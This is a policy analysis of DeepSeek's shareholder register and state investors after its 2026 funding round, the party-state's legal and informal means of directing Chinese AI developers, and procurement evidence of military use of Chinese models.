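### The second round and the November register

Talks on a second round began within weeks. In July DeepSeek suspended them, partly because Liang was annoyed that comments attributed to him from an investor meeting had spread online, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The company wanted at least 10 billion yuan at that point and eventually raised more than ten times as much.

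On November 17 DeepSeek registered its new shareholders. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all five direct shareholders. The last column follows from who manages each partnership.

| Direct shareholder | Stake | Who decides how it votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang, through the managing partner |
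| Hangzhou Chengli, for first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang, through the managing partner |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, is not among DeepSeek's shareholders, although press reports still sometimes describe it as the company's owner. The national AI fund raised its stake from 0.28 to 0.39 per cent by buying more shares, while every other shareholder's stake shrank.

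Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that owns 17.27 per cent of DeepSeek, has 31 outside investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the STAR Market Daily, lists their exact shares. China Mobile supplied 7.65 per cent of the partnership's capital, which gives it an indirect stake in DeepSeek of about 1.3 per cent. China Telecom supplied 2.87 per cent, which gives it about 0.5 per cent. At the price of the funding round, the two stakes cost about 8 billion and 3 billion yuan respectively.

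These percentages closely fit the leaked size of the round. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.57 per cent of the partnership, which implies that the partnership raised about 104.5 billion. At the same price per share, the national AI fund's new shares would have cost about 1 billion. The total is 105.5 billion yuan, the figure The Information had reported almost three weeks before the filing. The filing lists the partnership's registered capital as only 3.4 billion yuan, but that figure is a poor guide to the amount raised because it is about a thirtieth of what investors apparently paid.

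The register also supports the reported 27 per cent share for state investors. They had supplied only 2 per cent of the first round, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), a summary of The Information's report. China Mobile, China Telecom, the brokerage CITIC Securities, a fund linked to the insurer China Life and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC together supplied 24.9 per cent of the partnership's capital. A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC and the national AI fund's direct purchase bring the state's share of the whole round to about 27 per cent.

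State investors have bought about 5 per cent of DeepSeek over both rounds. This figure is not comparable with Moonshot's 18.1 per cent, because it includes all of China Telecom's stake, even though China Telecom has private shareholders, and excludes any government money in the venture funds that also invested. Those funds have many investors of their own, such as the Monolith fund, whose investors include thirteen listed companies, among them the video site Bilibili, a bubble-tea chain and the chip designer MetaX.

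### Who votes the investors' shares

郑 reports that the second-round investors have no votes in DeepSeek. A partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, holds their money and is a registered shareholder, so it probably does have votes. Shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles set a different rule, and the public register does not include DeepSeek's articles. The partnership's managing partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company that Liang owns 99 per cent of and that also manages the first-round partnership, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. Liang therefore votes the shares bought with the second-round investors' money, including about 8 billion yuan from China Mobile.

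If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls 99.6 per cent of them with about two-thirds of the economic interest. If the articles of association deny votes to both investor partnerships, the national AI fund's share of the votes rises to about half of one per cent, still too small to outvote Liang.

Its direct stake may be more useful for the information it brings. A shareholder in a Chinese limited company has a legal right to read the company's financial reports and the minutes of its shareholder and board meetings. China Mobile and Tencent are partners in an investment vehicle, so they do not automatically have that right. Investors in the second round also reportedly received little material about DeepSeek. So one part of the party-state can probably see more of DeepSeek's finances than the company's largest commercial backers can.

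Outsiders may soon be able to see less about who owns DeepSeek. To list in Shanghai, it must first become a joint-stock company, and Chinese law requires such a company to register only its founding shareholders. Outsiders might not learn who bought in after the conversion until the company published a prospectus.

### Checking WireScreen's figures

WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits if customers believe that important owners are hidden, but its DeepSeek figures agree with other sources. Its figure of 0.28 per cent for the national AI fund matches the July registration. It also put Liang's look-through stake at 81.6 per cent in August. The November share issue diluted existing holdings by about 17 per cent, which would reduce that stake to 67.4 per cent, and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives 67.42 per cent. For Zhipu, WireScreen takes its figures of 4.9 per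 cent for government bodies and 3.5 per cent for Tsinghua University from the listing prospectus.

Moonshot's figure of 18.1 per cent is plausible but much harder to check. Reproducing it would take dozens of filings, and WireScreen's report does not name the two largest funds on the register or show which chain of ownership leads to which government body. For now, the figure rests on WireScreen's calculation alone.

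WireScreen probably misinterprets another of its findings. It attributes 1.7 per cent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 per cent to Xu Chenye, both founders of Tencent, and treats this as personal exposure. The two figures add up to 2.7 per cent, close to the 2.8 per cent that Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought in June. Like Alibaba's managers, Tencent's founders own some of their group's mainland companies only on paper, so WireScreen most likely traced Tencent's own stake to the people named in the documents. WireScreen warns that such nominee arrangements can separate ownership from control, and an ownership chain leading to a government body could contain one too.

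### Tencent and Alibaba as owners of their rivals

Tencent has invested in all five developers that WireScreen studied, and Alibaba in three. Both also build leading models of their own. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 per cent in August. If Tencent paid the reported sums, its two investments in DeepSeek give it about 4 per cent of the company, around three times China Mobile's stake.

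These investments make commercial sense because AI developers spend much of what they raise on computing, which Tencent and Alibaba both sell. A stake also protects them if a rival's models turn out better than theirs. American cloud companies have done the same. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

Shared investors make it harder for an outsider to treat each developer as an independent competitor. Tencent might learn from one company what another is planning, or care less about which of them wins. But a stake does not guarantee access or influence. At MiniMax, Alibaba is a large shareholder but can easily be outvoted. Founder Yan Junjie's vehicles had 72.1 per cent of the votes when the company listed, through shares that carry extra votes. After a sale in July, they held 22.7 per cent of the shares.

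### Guidance funds, grants and cheap computing

Most state investment in Chinese start-ups passes through government guidance funds, which officials set up to steer money into favoured industries. Wang reports that these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital by the end of 2024. This figure reflects money promised more than money spent, and it includes about 1.3 trillion yuan for funds that build infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category much broader than developers of large models.

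The industry and finance ministries set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund in January 2025. The fund has bought DeepSeek shares twice, spending about 2 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of the fund's capital. Less than a year after the AI fund was set up, the government launched a 100 billion yuan venture fund. It passes its money to three regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private managers typically run.

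The central government has less control over where the money is finally invested than the totals suggest. Wang describes local officials who change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Many require companies they fund to invest in their area, so a start-up that receives money meant for a national AI strategy may have to invest in a particular city in return. For an outsider, a city's funding of a developer is therefore probably better evidence of local economic policy than of any plan in Beijing.

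Local governments also offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants for AI research, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025). Several cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, has budgeted up to 250 million yuan a year for them, and Shenzhen up to 500 million. This support can matter a great deal to a small start-up, but it is minor for a leading developer such as Zhipu, which spent 1.15 billion yuan on research computing in the first half of 2025.

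Discounts are harder to trace than grants. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a state-directed programme to build data centres and a support system for AI developers. If a state-owned data centre rents chips to a developer below cost, the developer's accounts show only a smaller bill. Listed companies must disclose significant government grants, but they don't have to estimate what their computing would have cost at market prices.

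A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party covers state support for Chinese developers in Annex B. The committees' chairmen write that leading developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The registers confirm that such funds and shareholders have invested in DeepSeek, but not that it needed the money, and private investors supplied nearly three-quarters of its second round. Subsidised computing could matter more, because computing is the largest cost, but there are few public figures for how much any of the five developers receives.

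### Influence without votes

An investor with few or no votes can still have leverage through its contract. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is also personally liable. A state-backed fund with such a clause could put heavy pressure on a founder who was short of cash.

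Cheng and Lim studied the corporate constitutions of Chinese AI companies and other documents, and concluded that the state is typically a minority investor that leaves daily business to the founders and influences larger decisions through board seats and preferred shares. Their cases include Baidu, Tencent and the surveillance company Yitu, so the pattern may not hold for newer developers. They also acknowledge that public documents cannot show every channel of influence. For instance, special management shares and party committees can give the state far more influence than the size of its investment would suggest.

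Suppliers can also have leverage. China Mobile and China Telecom run large cloud businesses, and DeepSeek needs a great deal of computing. If DeepSeek rented much of it from them, they could threaten to withdraw capacity, which would give them far more influence than their combined 1.8 per cent non-voting stake. The register lists them as investors but doesn't show whether they also supply DeepSeek.

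So far, Liang seems to have had most of the leverage in DeepSeek's fundraising. The company vetted its investors and rejected some. Those who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, according to 杨 in the STAR Market Daily. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a partnership. China Mobile and China Telecom accepted the terms.

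## How the party-state can direct the companies

Chinese officials have several ways to direct a company, whoever owns it. Liang Wenfeng can outvote every state shareholder in DeepSeek, but regulators can still direct the company without votes. Some of these methods are based on published laws, while others are phone calls or meetings that outsiders hear about only if someone leaks them.

### The duty to help the intelligence services

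Foreign governments worried about Chinese technology often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about that work secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence arms of the state security ministry, the police and the military ask for such help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution.

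Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. American officials generally interpret it as allowing the agencies to demand data from any Chinese company, anywhere. Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, had the most to lose from that interpretation. In 2018 it obtained an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the agencies could not use the law to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment, and that the law did not bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The words "in accordance with law" slightly support the firm's view, as does Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect the rights of organisations.

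Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because no Chinese company could realistically go to court to refuse the security services. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist on Chinese legislation, also thinks foreigners make too much of Article 7, partly because other laws give officials more specific powers. The Cybersecurity Law, for instance, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security bodies. Clarke and Daum are probably right that Article 7 adds little. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, and officials could get it in several ways.

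Nobody has published an Article 7 request to an AI developer, including the American officials who have alleged that DeepSeek helps Chinese intelligence. Recipients must keep requests secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often the agencies make them.

### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any enterprise with at least three full party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to let it operate. By the party's count, about 73 per cent of private enterprises had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the party organisation has the much vaguer formal job of promoting party policy, recruiting members and encouraging the business to obey the law.

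ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a public example of how party work can grow inside a private firm. In April 2018 regulators closed its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, over vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day, promised to strengthen party-building in the company and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode is poor evidence that a party committee was running ByteDance, because the order came from a regulator and the party work followed it.

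Outsiders can often learn that a company has a party committee and who leads it, since companies and local newspapers publicise the committee's study sessions and volunteer days. Outsiders can't read its minutes. The secretary is often one of the company's own managers, who may represent the firm's interests to the party as well as pass on the party's wishes to the firm.

Founders also have links to the party-state. Cheng and Lim cite research on China's top 100 private companies that found only five founders or controllers with no formal tie to the party-state. Such ties can serve the company. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, sat on the national political advisory body and used the position to propose rules that would speed up progress on driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

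### Special management shares

A special management share, usually called a golden share, is a small stake with unusual rights. Cheng and Lim describe a typical one as about 1 per cent of a company, with a veto over matters such as investment direction and executive appointments. The Communist Party proposed the idea in 2013 for state media companies that were taking in other investors, and officials later extended it to private internet firms.

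One of the main buyers is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), controls. The fund has taken stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In January 2023 the Financial Times found that a vehicle of the fund had bought 1 per cent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary, and that a new director had the same name as a CAC official. Another state-backed investor took a small stake in a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video site.

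These subsidiaries distribute news and entertainment, which the CAC regulates anyway, and they do not develop Alibaba's Qwen models. The national AI fund's direct stake in DeepSeek, 0.39 per cent, is about the size of a golden share, but no public record shows that it carries a veto. Outsiders can find the stake and the new director in the company register, but not the vetoes.

A state shareholder can also negotiate for influence when it buys an ordinary stake. When a China Mobile subsidiary agreed to buy 15 per cent of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, it obtained a seat on the board and another on a new committee that advises on strategy, large investments and research. China Mobile apparently obtained nothing comparable from DeepSeek.

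### Registration of algorithms and models

Developers deal with the registration system much more often than with these other means of control. Since March 2022, online services that could sway public opinion have had to register their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended this duty to generative AI. Before a developer offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must assess the model's safety, file documents about it and, in practice, wait for the CAC's approval.

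Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group of developers to get clearance, at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Technical guidance from February 2024 gives some idea of the test. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Political content is high on the guidance's list of risks.

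The CAC's public lists give each service's name, company, location and registration date. The regulator does not publish the supporting files, so Chinese officials know much more than outsiders about how developers choose their training data.

Officials may still know little about the most advanced work. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the mainland public. A developer could train a model stronger than any registered model and use it only for its own research without having to register it. This exemption is the most important feature of the system for a rival government worried about unreleased models.

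### Travel limits

Chinese law allows officials to stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. Officials can also advise people not to go. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's affiliate, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff.

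The reports do not make clear whether officials imposed the passport rule or a company did so because it feared losing its engineers to rivals. Outsiders mostly learn of such travel limits from unnamed employees or when a researcher misses a foreign conference, which can happen for many innocent reasons. The limits also reduce what outsiders can learn about other subjects, since researchers who stay at home have fewer chances to talk to foreign colleagues.

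### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

Chinese officials want developers to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. They can press for this through customs, conditions on state-funded data centres, or private advice. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

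The same newspaper reported that DeepSeek faced gentler pressure. After the success of R1, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training repeatedly ran into technical problems, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. If the account is right, following the official advice delayed DeepSeek, but the company could drop the advice when it did not work.

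Outsiders can see the results of this pressure more easily than the instructions. They could notice that H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong without a published order. But if they see only that a company has bought fewer Nvidia chips, they can't easily tell whether it was obeying officials, saving money or short of supply.

### The blocked sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as research or building a website. Chinese founders developed it in China and moved the company's headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy the company. Press reports put the price at more than $2 billion.

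China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it.

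Neither the buyer nor the seller had its headquarters in China. Chinese officials still had leverage over the deal because the technology and the founders came from China, and the founders were back within their reach. After this, other developers with an offshore parent, such as Moonshot and MiniMax, had little reason to assume that the parent would protect them.

The case also shows how late the state can act. Manus had moved abroad months before the review began, and officials apparently did not stop it. By April, Meta had had time to study what it was buying. Cancelling a sale returns the shares but cannot erase what the buyer's engineers have learned. The agency announced its decision, but the notice was very short and gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials objected to Manus's technology in particular or wanted to discourage other founders from leaving.

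### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC was investigating how DeepSeek and Moonshot handled user data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Anthropic had set off the inquiry with a 154-page report on September 10. The report accused seven Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. It also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending their users' sensitive data to Claude, which would mean that people using a Chinese chatbot were unknowingly passing their questions to an American company.

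Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC summoned all seven developers, then concentrated on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials questioned staff at both companies. When the story appeared on September 22, the officials had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The inquiry was potentially serious because the CAC can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court.

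Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet it was not the CAC's focus. The CAC therefore seems to have cared less about distillation than about Chinese data leaving the country, which it regulates. If it needed a foreign company's report to discover a large leak by two of China's most prominent developers, it probably sees little of what they do from day to day.

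This inference is reasonable but not certain. The CAC may have known about the practice and tolerated it until Anthropic made it embarrassing. Questioning employees would be consistent with either explanation, because officials do it both to find out what happened and to build a case about something they already know.

A more sceptical observer could read the inquiry as a signal to outsiders. The day before Anthropic published its report, the commerce ministry dismissed American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation as groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In the same month, Beijing and Washington set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. An inquiry would let Beijing reject the American complaint about distillation while showing Washington and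 foreign customers that it disciplines its companies.

The CAC's inquiry was probably a real attempt to find out what had happened, and officials may have welcomed the impression it made abroad. The CAC did not announce it, which is the main reason to doubt that it was meant as a signal to foreigners. A government that wanted foreigners to notice its strictness could have published a notice, as it did with Manus, though officials can also send signals by leaking. The commerce ministry's statement does not contradict the inquiry, because the ministry was defending distillation as a technique and the CAC was asking about personal and sensitive data.

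If officials were in fact surprised, a rival in any agreement to slow AI development could not rely on Beijing's word alone that Chinese developers were complying. Even if Beijing were sincere, it might not know whether they were.

### The proposed controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and AI chip design.

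A post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the limits in more detail. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises it. The main categories for models and agents are these:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restriction |
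| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| Other agents above a set level of performance | Restriction |

For large models, the catalogue also sets numerical thresholds of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability in the global top ten. The first matches California's figure, and outsiders would find it just as hard to apply to a Chinese model. Chinese officials would have good grounds to ask for a model's size and amount of training data, because they would need both to enforce the rule. The third threshold depends on which ranking officials choose.

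Most of what foreign users do with Chinese AI would fall outside the controls. A developer could keep offering a restricted model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. The controls apply when the technology itself moves abroad, such as when a foreign company installs a restricted model on its own machines. Technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt, and new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences.

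The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry also cites security, saying the revision is meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write and alter malicious software on their own. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), gives a more competitive reason, saying the catalogue can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. Global Times is a party-owned newspaper, so his comment is probably close to what officials want readers to think.

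Without waiting for the final version, the ministries have required exporters since October 16 to register transfers of the listed technologies, including some already under way. The requirement covers licences for use abroad and any change that gives a foreign entity ownership or control of the technology. Officials would now probably learn of a sale like that of Manus before it closed.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported on October 22, again citing Yuyuan Tantian, that both had completed the procedure for open-source release and licensing abroad. This speed suggests that the procedure was more like a filing than a thorough technical examination. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open foreign markets to the company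 for the first time.

The news came from a state-affiliated account, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. But 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds, from its own reporting, that MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some unreleased ones. Officials may therefore learn about certain models before the public does, which the rules on domestic chatbots would not reliably ensure. The registration need not cover a model that MiniMax means to keep for itself.

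Some companies may prefer the new system. The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad told 财联社 that smaller firms used to have to guess where the legal limits were, so they often held back from foreign business.

The proposal was still a draft in early December 2026. The public comment period closed on November 15, and public reports show no final catalogue since then. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* cites a Reuters source who expected the ministries to finish the catalogue before 2027 and issue guidance afterwards. The official notice gives no effective date, so for now the companies must register but are not subject to the new bans and restrictions.

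Officials' treatment of open weights matters particularly to outsiders, who would lose their best means of testing what Chinese developers can do if officials began to refuse licences for open releases. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities were discussing possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it could stop them.

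### Routine steering and powers in reserve

Officials have strong powers over these companies, but that doesn't show how often they use each one. Registration is routine, and advice about chips appears to be too, since it leaks regularly. Officials rarely block foreign takeovers, and a public order to stop training a model would be new. Use of the intelligence law is the hardest to judge because outsiders can't count how often officials invoke it.

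Local governments deal with companies far more often than Beijing does, and Cheng and Lim find that they rely more on financial incentives than on commands to bring AI firms into line with national goals. Besides subsidies, they offer land and cheap electricity. Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, used both to attract data centres from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. Local officials have a personal reason to be generous, since their superiors judge them partly on growth and technological progress.

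Local governments also offer leniency. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis commercially in 2022, when China had no national law on who was liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and one hit a pedestrian that year. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021 but received formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. In return, the companies provided investment and projects that officials could show to their superiors.

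Cheng and Lim's finding is useful evidence against the idea that Chinese AI firms mainly carry out orders, but it has limits. Cheng and Lim chose their cases, and the clearest examples of leniency involve taxis and drones, which city officials can observe locally. Beijing may be much less lenient about a large model that it considers vital to national security. Their sources are also mostly public, and subsidies leave more public documents than private commands do, so their evidence is consistent with commands being either rare or secret.

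The party-state's powers can also affect companies without being used. Cheng and Lim suggest that firms adjust their plans to what they think officials expect, without formal instructions. After Ant Group's cancelled share offering and the Manus decision, a founder can know that some deals are unwise without an official saying so. Outsiders, and perhaps sometimes the founders themselves, cannot easily tell this caution from ordinary business judgement.

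Most of the formal controls apply when a company does something visible, such as launching a chatbot, selling itself to a foreign buyer or sending a model abroad. An internal training run involves none of these. Officials could almost certainly stop a run they knew about by summoning the founder, since the company would have little choice but to obey. But a developer that quietly kept training would not trigger a registration or an export filing. To enforce a pause, Beijing would need regular information about how companies use their chips, and none of these rules clearly provides it.

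## Evidence of work for the Chinese military

The party-state could order a developer to work for the armed forces, but that doesn't mean any developer does. American officials say that several already help the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. If so, those developers have more to hide, and Beijing has a stronger reason to keep foreign inspectors away from them. But "helping the PLA" can mean anything from designing software for a military drone to publishing a model that an army hospital later downloads.

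### Four levels of involvement

| Level | What the developer does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Publishes a model, which a military unit installs by itself | A tender or research paper that names the model |
| Contractor | Publishes a model, which another company builds into a product for the PLA | A contract award to the other company |
| Service | Sells the PLA computing power, access to a model or technical help | A contract with the developer, or a payment to it |
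| Military order | Builds or adapts a system to the PLA's specification | A development contract, or military staff working with the developer's engineers |

At the download and contractor levels, the developer may not know that the PLA is using its model, and it can do little to stop this once the weights are public. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model prohibited military use. The more permissive licence it adopted in 2025 dropped that ban, but this probably made little difference to any PLA unit. At the service and military order levels, the developer has agreed to take part, willingly or under pressure.

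In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which puts all four at the service level or above. Few people call these companies state programs because of the contracts, so military sales alone are a poor reason to call a Chinese developer a state program.

### DeepSeek in the procurement records

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to the Taipei Times version of the story, the official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related defence organisations. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, and that its help went beyond open access to its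 models.

Reuters could not verify the procurement data. The claim about technology services is more serious, because it would put DeepSeek at the service level, but the story names no institution, contract or date. The claim deserves some weight because the official may well have seen intelligence that the government could not publish, but outsiders have only the word of one unnamed person.

The 150 mentions are easier to assess because researchers outside government have read many similar documents. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, counts dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents but could not verify all of these tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025).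 DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military uses of its AI, BusinessWorld reports.

A tender describes what a buyer wants, and the buyer can name an open model in it without contacting the developer. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese military asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of the November report by two US House committees. A buyer who will accept either of two rival companies' models is probably planning to install a free copy or pay a contractor to do it.

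The committees' inquiry into American companies supports this reading. Airbnb told them that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit can likewise run Qwen without paying its developer or signing an agreement with it.

Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judges it very likely that the PLA has used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Nobody takes such use as evidence that Meta works for the PLA. Some tenders that name DeepSeek also involve Meta's technology. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run research with "DeepSeek-70B" and other models. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Meta's Llama retrained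 on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe that request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found that PLA units had asked for DeepSeek-based systems to translate documents, analyse flight paths, command groups of uncrewed vehicles and support "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent penetration". The PLA evidently wants these models for more than paperwork, but the requests do not show that anyone delivered a working system.

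The companies that win the contracts generally did not make the models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, private firms have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a privately owned company that sells servers built around Huawei chips and is eligible for classified projects. Most of the documented military use of DeepSeek therefore involves downloaded models or tools supplied by contractors.

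DeepSeek's engineers could still be helping these contractors informally, which a tender would not record. Some military researchers have written that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms and that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Their complaints are weak evidence against informal help, because these researchers would have less reason to write about the defects of the public versions if DeepSeek were tailoring models for the PLA.

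McFaul and Bresnick also write that, as far as they know, commercial developers and not the government are building China's most capable models. The tenders fit that view, since PLA units would have less reason to ask for DeepSeek or Qwen if a state laboratory could give them something better. But a very secret program might not share its models with ordinary units, so the tenders cannot rule one out.

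### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) provide the best systematic evidence in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, robots, simulators and data processing as well as language models.

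In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers attributed subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could, then studied the 338 organisations with two or more contracts. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
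|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

Nontraditional vendors won about 48 per cent of the contracts in this group but only 26 per cent of the disclosed contract value. The 48 per cent figure relies on an estimate of how many contracts state-owned enterprises won, based on their average contract value and the share of notices that give no value. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence-linked research institutions. China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence conglomerate, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise.

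Some private Chinese companies clearly do work commissioned by the military. iFlytek Digital, which iFlytek's executives own, won 20 contracts, including one to develop a speech-processing and translation system. Sichuan Tengden, a company founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that the force has flown around Japan and Taiwan.

None of the five AI developers is among the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile. Only five of the organisations they studied are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. The researchers could still have missed a developer that worked as a subcontractor or won only one contract, since they did not classify organisations with a single contract.

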